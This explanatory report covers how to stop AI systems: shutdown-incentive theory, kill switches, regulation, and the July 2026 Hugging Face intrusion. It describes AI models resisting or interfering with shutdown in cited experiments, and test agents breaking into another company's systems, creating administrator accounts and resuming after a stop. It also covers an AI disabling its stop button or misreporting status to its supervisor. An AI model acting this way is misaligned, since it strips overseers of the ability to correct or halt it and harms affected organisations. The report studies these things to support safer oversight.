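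Thorstad reports that Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that most goals a system might have learned would favour staying on. They considered a situation absent from training and assumed that all goals consistent with the training were equally likely. For any goal that favours shutdown, they could swap the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to some condition the system can keep returning to. This produces an equally likely goal under which a patient system would stay on. If there are many such conditions, goals that favour shutdown are rare.

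Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because networks carry over much of what they learn to new situations. A system trained to honour stop requests in many settings will probably honour one in a new setting, but a safeguard in a critical application needs more certainty than that.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine does best to leave its off switch alone. The machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

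Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action being worth 10 to the person and 0.1 to it being worth −20, and estimates that a shutdown is worth 0. The person chooses wrongly at rate e.

| Choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |
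| Wait for a person who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 9 − 11e |

Waiting for a person who always decides correctly gains 2 points over acting at once, because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting for such a person is the best choice if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

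If the person can make mistakes, waiting is worthwhile only when 9 − 11e is more than 7, so the error rate e must be below about 0.18. A person who errs one time in ten, the HSE's typical figure for a missed action, is still worth consulting, because waiting is then worth 7.9. Waiting for a person who guesses is worth only 3.5.

The limit becomes stricter as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, the person may err only about 2 percent of the time. A machine that is certain expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from waiting, so it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. This is a serious problem for neural networks because they can be confident and wrong, which is when a stop is most needed.

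Designers could strengthen the machine's incentive to wait by making it less confident. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so adding more uncertainty would make it less useful.

They also say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. That is sensible, but it means the car judges the competence of whoever presses the button, whereas an emergency stop on a machine has to work for anyone who can reach it.

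The main objection is that the game assumes a machine that aims to benefit the person and treats a press of the switch as evidence about how to do so. If training has produced some other goal, the machine learns nothing useful from the press and loses its incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness, which is that the machine in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch and consult those sources before deciding.

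Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the machine's choice then depends on five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine that learns people's wishes from their choices. If people sometimes err, the machine can remain under their supervision only if it tracks its own uncertainty, which a standard network that gives a single prediction does not do. People choosing between options they cannot compare may also choose differently on different days. The machine treats this as error, which weakens its reason to wait.

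### What a learner picks up from interruptions

A system can also become biased against interruptions without planning ahead, just by learning from its rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. In the same way, a robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do so.

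Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data to remove the bias may introduce another one. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so the robot learns as if it had chosen the forced action itself. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the robot updates its estimates.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate a little towards a target, where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards:

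Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value of any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action actually taken in s′)

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0 (ignoring the discount). Q-learning values the trip at 1, because it uses the best available action even when a person forces the robot to stop. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which is a forced stop half the time, so its estimate settles at about 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa can be made safe too with a simple change, which in effect makes its update use an action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

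"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an idealised learner, one that no real computer could run, can be made safe to interrupt. The paper offers this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system would have to resist shutdown.

The main objection is that these results describe learners that can try everything repeatedly. The proof for Q-learning assumes a limited number of situations and a robot that can always return to each of them. A car that has killed someone cannot return to the situation before the crash. The proof also assumes that the designers specified the right rewards, and it covers only the bias from interruptions during learning. A system that already pursues the wrong goal, and has information about its stop button, could still have a reason to disable it.

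If people always interrupt the robot in a certain situation, it may never learn what to do there. The proof therefore requires the robot to ignore some stop signals during training, though the share it ignores must fall towards zero. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of stop signals after a million steps. In a critical application, it would be better to accept slower or poorer learning and have a stop that always works.

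### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Thornley asked whether any system could do three things at once: shut down when someone presses its button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved three theorems, each under conditions that look harmless, such as the system having consistent preferences.

1. A system that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which someone presses it will try to cause a press.
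2. A system that distinguishes well enough between better and worse outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A system patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

Suppose a system scores 10 if nobody presses the stop button and 0 if someone does. It estimates a 10 percent chance of a press if it leaves the button alone and a 1 percent chance if it interferes with the button. Leaving the button alone then gives an expected score of 9 and interfering gives 9.9, so the system gains by interfering whenever the act itself lowers its score by less than 0.9.

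To illustrate the third theorem, suppose the result comes five steps later. A system that halves the value of a result for each step of delay would accept an immediate loss of at most about 0.03 to interfere. A system that reduces the value by only 1 percent per step would accept a loss of up to about 0.86. Designers could make the system safer by having it value later results less, but a system that valued them very little could not plan a delivery route or a course of treatment.

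The second theorem shows why an obvious remedy, making the system exactly indifferent between being shut down and carrying on, is fragile. If two outcomes are exactly equal in value, the slightest improvement to one makes it preferable. A delivery robot might be indifferent on an ordinary day, but one extra parcel to deliver would give it a reason to keep running. To stay indifferent, it would have to ignore such differences, which would make it less useful.

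To be sure that a system will not interfere with its shutdown button, designers would have to make it violate at least one of Thornley's conditions. On a first look, he found no condition that designers could clearly train a useful system to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

The main objection, from Thorstad, is that the first theorem describes a system that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and a system that takes this evidence seriously may prefer to shut down. One of Thornley's conditions is that the system does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. A system that respects people's wishes would probably violate this condition, because it would consider ignoring a request bad in itself.

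Thorstad argues convincingly against the claim that capable systems will generally resist a shutdown even when a catastrophe threatens. His argument is less reassuring for a safety engineer, because it relies on the system having learned to respect people's wishes, and nobody can verify that in a black-box network with the necessary confidence. It also requires that the request come before the system interferes, and a system that expects a stop might disable the button in advance.

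Thorstad also objects that a remedy based on Thornley's work makes agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In Thorstad's example, a game ends after two moves unless the agent visits a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to extend the game and collect more coins, but an agent trained in this way does so only about half the time. The game's designer can make the resulting loss as large as they like. This loss may be acceptable for a machine that should never decide how long to run, but a rescue robot with no preference for longer runs might let its battery go flat.

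### Ranking the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking the stop command above every other objective. The more usual approach is to penalize the system for disobeying. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the system obeys when its task is worth 10 points to it but disobeys when the task is worth 1,001. A larger penalty raises the task value at which the system disobeys, but a task worth more than the penalty will still lead it to disobey.

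Under a strict ranking, the system first compares its options by whether they obey a stop command, and considers the task only when options tie. No task, however valuable, can justify disobedience. The ranking must also depend on whether anyone has given the command, because a system that always preferred to be off would shut itself down unasked.

The main objection is that a network may not learn the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues accept that the ranking is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. A network that gives each option a single finite score can only approximate an infinite difference between options. A programmer could write the ranking into conventional software, but the software would still have to determine which options count as disobeying. If a neural network made that judgement, that network would need validating too.

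An absolute priority can also produce strange behaviour when the system is uncertain. If the ranking covered future commands as well, a driverless taxi might refuse to enter a tunnel because no benefit to its passengers could outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance that a stop signal would not get through.

A system that prioritizes stop commands is also easy for an unauthorized person to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models that obeyed genuine stop requests most readily also tended to obey false ones when they had no way to check the source. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name.

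A system that always obeys a stop command can still be unsafe if stopping is dangerous. Perez reports that Benavoli and colleagues say their solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the move to a safe state.

Perez also describes the opposite approach, which Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2026. The system's main goal would be to get itself shut down, and useful work would be secondary. A weak system could not get past its restrictions to shut itself down, so it would do the work. A system strong enough to get past them would shut itself down before it did anything worse. But the safeguard helps only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which nobody can guarantee. In a critical application, the easiest way for such a system to get shut down might also be to behave dangerously until a supervisor presses the button.

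### A stop that needs no cooperation

Biyani and colleagues, Thorstad and the newspaper Financial Express report laboratory experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which some AI models interfered with a shutdown or kept working after being asked to stop, at rates ranging from zero to over 90 percent. These rates do not measure how often systems resist in real use. Perez points out that the scenarios are artificial, the models often suspect a test, and nobody has real-world rates. Agents have also got round controls outside such experiments, most notably in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but a rate cannot be estimated from one incident.

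If the safeguards are allowed to miss only one dangerous failure in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a hypothetical system that ignored one stop request in 100 would cause at least ten times the tolerable harm, even with a perfect monitor and supervisor. Trials could provide evidence of a lower refusal rate only if the system responds to real stop requests as it does to tests.

The stop therefore must not depend on the system's cooperation. *Human Control* (2023) mathematically models the system's decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, so a command can cause the shutdown whatever the system decides. A stop circuit outside the learned system shuts down a car or a factory robot in this way, provided that the system has no way to disable the circuit.

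Training a system to accept a stop is still useful because a cooperative system is less likely to do damage in the seconds before the stop takes effect, and it may reach a safe state more smoothly. But a safety case should not rely on this training, because nobody can yet show that it has worked in every situation.

A separate circuit also does not prevent a system from influencing the person at the button. Thornley mentions that an advanced agent might make promises or threats to avoid a shutdown. More simply, it might report that all is well. If a plant's control network also writes the supervisor's status reports, the supervisor may never learn of a reason to press the button. The supervisor therefore needs some information that the network cannot alter, such as readings from separate temperature and pressure gauges.

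## Stopping AI agents that run in many places

A separate stop circuit works for a car because everything that moves the car is inside it, but the parts of an AI agent may be spread across several places. For example, a company's payment agent might be a program on a rented server that uses a model in another company's data centre and makes payments through a bank.

Most agents work in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the task and what has happened so far. The model returns the next action, such as "pay invoice 4071", and the program carries it out using a password or other credential for the relevant account. The program then sends the result to the model and receives the next action. People can interrupt this loop at several points, but anything outside the interrupted part keeps running.

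### Five places to intervene

| Action | What may keep running | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Other copies of the agent, jobs it has started or scheduled, and instructions it has already sent | Whoever runs the computer |
| Revoke its credentials | The agent itself, and its access through any other credentials it has found or created | Whoever issued the credentials |
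| Cut its network access | Work on the local machine, and work that outside systems have already accepted | Whoever runs the network |
| Halt the model service that the agent uses | The agent's program, which may switch to another model, and instructions already sent | The company that runs the service |
| Withdraw the model from all users | Copies of the model on other people's computers | The developer, for the copies it controls |

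Ending the process is the simplest step, and it may be enough if only one copy is running. But if a command to end a copy works 99 percent of the time, independently for each copy, the chance of ending all 50 copies of an agent is only about 60 percent. With 1,200 copies, about 12 would keep running. It is therefore safer to stop something every copy needs, such as a shared account or the model service. Staff also cannot assume that a stop command has worked, since researchers found in 2026 that the pause and cancel functions in common agent software do not always prevent further actions.

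A wider stop requires less knowledge of the agent but affects more bystanders. Staff can end a process only if they know which one is the agent's, whereas they can halt a model service knowing only which model the agent uses. Halting the service also cuts off all its other customers. Under the earlier rule for pressing a stop button, a wider stop needs stronger evidence because using it needlessly does more harm. Ideally, an operator has a narrow stop that staff can use on slight suspicion and a wider one in case the narrow one fails.

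### Payments that outlast the agent

An opinion article in Gulf News uses a payment agent to show why stopping an agent is not enough. If the agent has already sent an instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel that instruction.

Suppose the agent sends its bank one payment instruction a minute, and the bank holds each instruction for 15 minutes before paying. At 10:00 the agent starts approving forged invoices. An employee notices at 10:30 and ends the agent's process. By then the agent has sent 30 bad instructions, and the bank has paid 15 of them. The bank can cancel the other 15 if the employee contacts it immediately, but only five if the employee waits until 10:40. If the employee waits until 10:45, the bank will have paid all 30, even though the agent has been off since 10:30.

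The agent may also have changed a supplier's bank details. In that case, an employee who pays the supplier by hand next month will send the money to the wrong account. A full response therefore has several steps:

1. Revoke the agent's access to the bank, in case another copy is running.
2. Get a list of its instructions from the bank, because the agent's own records may be wrong.
3. Cancel the pending payments and try to recover the completed ones.
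4. Find and correct any scheduled jobs and altered records.
5. Restart the agent only after these checks.

Some effects are irreversible, such as a payment that a thief has withdrawn or a chemical that a plant has released, so safeguards against them must apply before the agent acts. If the bank had held each payment for 45 minutes, it could have cancelled all 30, and the suppliers would hardly have noticed the delay. Narrowing an agent's role also helps, since an agent that only reviews invoices does not need permission to release money. Neither measure suits an agent that steers a vehicle, because a steering command cannot wait 45 minutes.

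### What the UK's cyber security agency advises

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the NCSC's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough. Operators may also need to restrict its network access quickly and disconnect it from the infrastructure that runs its model. Without that connection, the agent's program cannot get its next action, even if staff have not found every copy of it.

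Much of the other advice makes a stop easier. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's access without locking out people or other agents. It recommends credentials that expire quickly, and suggests that a separate server add them to the agent's requests without revealing them to the agent, so that the agent has no copy to use elsewhere. Where practicable, logs should be impossible to alter, which would help staff find the effects that remain after a stop. Organisations may want to begin by running agents only during office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

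Isolating an agent can change which methods of stopping it work. At the strictest of the four levels of network restriction the NCSC describes, the agent has no outside connection and its model runs locally. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but cutting the network will no longer stop it, so the operator needs a way to shut down the machine itself.

The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up.

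### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, was the first to notice that agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. Perez notes that the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

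The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. The company's technical report describes how it discovered that they were behind the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff began stopping the tests before they had found any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

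Hugging Face could replace its credentials and repair its servers, but it had no control over the agents. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face's local stop protected its own systems, but between 13 and 19 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a group of its research computers.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it stopped more and more of the activity over the following days.

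| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | The test runs then in progress, after the alert |
| 20 July | The test as a whole, and at first all outgoing network access from the research environment |
| By 23 July | All reported work with the family of models involved, whose parameters it locked away |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Another version of the model, which it had overlooked |

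OpenAI controlled the model, the tests and its own research computers, so it was in a very good position to stop the agents. Even so, OpenAI took ten days after the alert to shut down the last version it reported. That version got little use, so the delay may not have added much danger. To clean up after the agents, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised computers.

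An earlier stop had not lasted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May a team at the company saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

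OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done.

The company afterwards paused reinforcement-learning training for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. However, the payment agent in the earlier example could send 30 more instructions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

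The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster in a separate incident, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes. The institute detected unauthorised activity by agents it was testing, ended its tests and isolated the affected environments. Later the same day, all users (presumably the institute's own) lost access to the models. Because the institute had detected the activity itself, it did not first have to find out whose agents they were.

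### Is a universal switch impossible?

After the Hugging Face incident, American politicians proposed laws that would require an off-switch for advanced AI. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider such switches impractical, though it cites no survey. One reason it gives is that AI systems run in many data centres around the world, and these centres have backup systems to keep work going during an outage.

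This is a good argument against relying on pulling a power cable, but a less convincing one against a switch for one company's service, because a company that can update its service in every data centre can usually turn it off there too. Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users in June 2026.

Open-weight models are much harder to stop. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. The developers can stop offering the download but cannot recall the copies. A switch built into the software would not solve this, because whoever controls the software can remove the switch.

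A switch that could shut down AI everywhere could also do great harm. The Indian Express points out that power grids and financial systems are interconnected, so suddenly shutting down the AI they use could disrupt daily life. Some of these services are fail-operational, like the aircraft and ventilators discussed earlier, and would need something else to take over from the AI. Hackers who gained control of the switch could cause the same disruption deliberately.

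In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible" today and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. He recommends instead that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's agents out of their systems. Other security specialists suggest giving each agent an identity with limited permissions that staff can revoke, and sending its requests through a gateway that checks for sudden changes, such as unusually large data transfers.

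Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. If an agent's credentials last an hour and staff stop renewing them, the agent loses access within an hour, or after 30 minutes on average. This works even if a stop command never reaches the agent, much as a chemical plant shuts down when it loses a signal. But renewal must require a decision from outside the agent, and the agent must be unable to create new credentials. OpenAI's agents created their own when they set up administrator accounts.

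These specialists work for companies that sell security products and services, so they have an interest in recommending such measures. The measures are familiar, though, and Hugging Face showed that a local defence can stop an intrusion by agents whose owner is unknown. But every potential victim needs its own defence. An agent that fails to get into a well-defended company can try another, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model will not revoke its credentials.

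The operator of a hospital or power plant needs to stop one agent from affecting one site, which does not require a universal switch that stops every copy of the model. The operator can stop the agent at the site's own controls, even if copies run elsewhere. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep a working stop at each site where someone can halt an agent, which is much more achievable than a universal switch.

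### Off-switches in chips

Every copy of a model needs chips to run on, so some experts have suggested building off-switches into GPUs, the processors that run most large neural networks. Such a switch could in principle stop a model even if its user had removed every safeguard from the software.

The Indian Express reports that redesigning the chips could take years, because the change must not reduce their performance. Chips already in use would lack the switch, so open-weight models could keep running on them. Hackers could seize control here too, and a security flaw in a chip may be harder to repair than one in software. Governments would also have to agree on who could use the switch, and many would be reluctant to let another country turn off their computers.

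A chip also performs the same kinds of calculation for a dangerous agent as for a system that reads hospital scans. Without a reliable way to tell them apart, the switch would stop everything on that chip. Developers would then face the monitoring problem again, and each false alarm would do much more harm.

Some hardware protections have the more modest aim of monitoring agents and isolating those that exceed their limits. IT Brew mentions Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, as one of them. An organisation can adopt these protections without waiting for a global agreement, but they don't cover agents on other people's machines.

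## Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

Any method of stopping an AI system needs someone with the right to use it and a good enough reason to do so. Perez argues that stopping depends on institutions as much as on devices, and he asks four questions about any stop:

1. What can people stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
3. What evidence justifies stopping it?
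4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

Anyone present may press the stop button on an escalator, because anyone can see the danger. A driverless taxi is a harder case. A passenger who sees the car heading into floodwater has reason enough to stop that car. Only the company can see that 50 of its cars made the same mistake that week, which might be reason to stop the whole fleet.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

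On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Automatic classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of these safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

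According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier that blocked the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The government never published its order, so this account depends largely on Anthropic's statements and press reports.

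The answer to Perez's first question explains why the stop was so wide. Anthropic could switch off a model it ran, and Perez cites a report that it had 90 minutes to do so. But it could not switch the model off only for foreigners, so American users lost access too.

The government relied on export controls for its authority, because no American AI law gave anyone the power to halt a running model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence.

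The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Neither published estimates that would let an outsider apply the earlier rule for pressing a stop button. Anthropic knew the model best and had the most to lose from withdrawing it. The government may have had intelligence that it could not share, but no outsider could check whether it did.

The restart was better organised than the stop. Anthropic fixed a specific fault, the government checked the fix, and access returned in stages. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restarting it.

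### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a fuller answer to the first question than American law does. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring and AI safety components in certain products. Their providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can

- understand the system's abilities and limits,
- stay alert to automation bias,
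- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or override the output, and
- "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state.

The provider builds the stop, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must ensure that someone can use it. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

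Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, and its nurses notice that the system ranks people with a certain heart condition too low. The hospital must stop using the system and report the problem. Other hospitals may keep using it until they notice the fault themselves, the provider recalls it, or the authority acts. If a patient has died, the provider has up to ten days to report the incident to the authority.

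Perez finds that the Act does not define a safe state or say what must happen before a system restarts. Public authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or disabled, but they have no power over the stop button. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because one law cannot specify a safe state for both recruitment software and a ventilator. The lack of restart rules is harder to defend, since a general law could at least require someone to record why a system is fit to resume.

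A deployer may also know too little to use its power well. It monitors the system by following the provider's instructions, and the provider may depend on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with staff at an Italian bank. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the deployer may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully when the model's developer shares too little technical information. They studied recruitment, but a hospital would face the same difficulty if its software relied on a model it could not inspect.

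According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer also points out that a regulator can easily check whether a company has assigned and trained a supervisor, but not whether the supervisor would catch a failure.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the supporting technical standards. Under the Act, a provider who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements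 it covers, so the standards will largely determine what counts as an adequate stop.

The stop clause also does not apply directly to many of the most dangerous machines. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own safety laws.

### Supervisors of autonomous machines

One such law is the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, most of which applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift in a warehouse. Each machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it from a distance. This supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and may do so only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, and it must not run when the supervisory function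 is off.

This is close to the strong reading of "cannot be fully validated without", because the law treats the supervisor as part of the machine. It also answers Perez's questions more precisely than the AI Act does, since the supervisor has a short list of permitted actions and a view of the working area to base them on.

But the supervisor still depends partly on the machine's alerts, as remote staff do with driverless taxis. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so the manufacturer and the warehouse have to work out how many is safe.

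### The kill function in financial trading

Financial regulators dealt with fast, automated decisions long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a mistake in a software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The update accidentally reactivated an old function that was still on the eighth. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes.

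Knight had evidence of the fault before trading began. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error that morning, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too and made things worse. Staff had the authority to act, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no written procedure for such an emergency.

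The loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute. If it had built up evenly, a complete stop after five minutes would have limited it to about 50 million.

Since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through, on every exchange it uses. Other rules cover authority and evidence:

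- The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.
- Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function, or constant contact with someone who does.
- Its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- The exchange must be able to cancel a firm's orders itself, for example if the firm cannot do so for technical reasons.

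These rules are a good model for AI agents that act through a few known channels. The exchange's power is especially useful because it works even if the firm has lost control of its own computers. A bank could have a similar power over a company's payment agent.

The comparison has limits. Even with a kill function, Knight would have had to sell the shares it had already bought by mistake. Cancelling a waiting order is unlikely to injure anyone, whereas stopping a ventilator might. An agent with access to email, websites and a company's files also has many more ways to act than a trading program.

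### Seven binding provisions in forty instruments

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven that contain a binding power or duty to stop something. Three concern a system in operation (one each from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam). The other four mainly concern a service or a licence (two from China, one from South Korea and one from California). The California rule, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

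The survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out vehicle codes and other laws for particular industries, so it understates the powers over critical applications. For example, California had the authority to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. The gap Perez identifies is mainly in general AI law, which matters most for agents that work across many industries.

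South Korea has the most direct shutdown power in the survey. Under a provision from 2020, the head of any central government agency can require a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

The advantage is that the trigger does not depend on the company's judgement, and officials need not wait until someone is hurt. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown that a company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into the shutdown function but does not require companies to build it.

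In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

### What stopped harmful AI in practice

Perez also examined what had happened when AI caused harm, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, and decided many of the harder cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

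In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop acting in real time | 32 |

Many harms, such as a car crash, are over before anyone could react, and Perez does not normally count a later withdrawal as a stop, so the 80 percent figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons. The distinction between a stop and a later withdrawal is hard to draw consistently. He counts Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child.

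In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, and Perez asked whether the technology to stop the system was missing or the legal authority to require the use of that technology.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92 percent |
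| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90 percent |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83 percent |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20 percent |

Authority was missing in 80 percent of these cases overall, but the last row is the relevant one for critical applications. When AI caused physical harm, people usually lacked the technology to stop it. The technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases where systems acted with little supervision. A law that gives officials the right to order a stop would do little in such cases unless it also required companies to build a way to stop the system.

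The numbers for physical harm are small, and 18 of the 51 cases with missing technology involved chatbots, such as ones that gave dangerous medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it needs checking with new data. Still, the difference between physical and other harms is too large to be due to chance.

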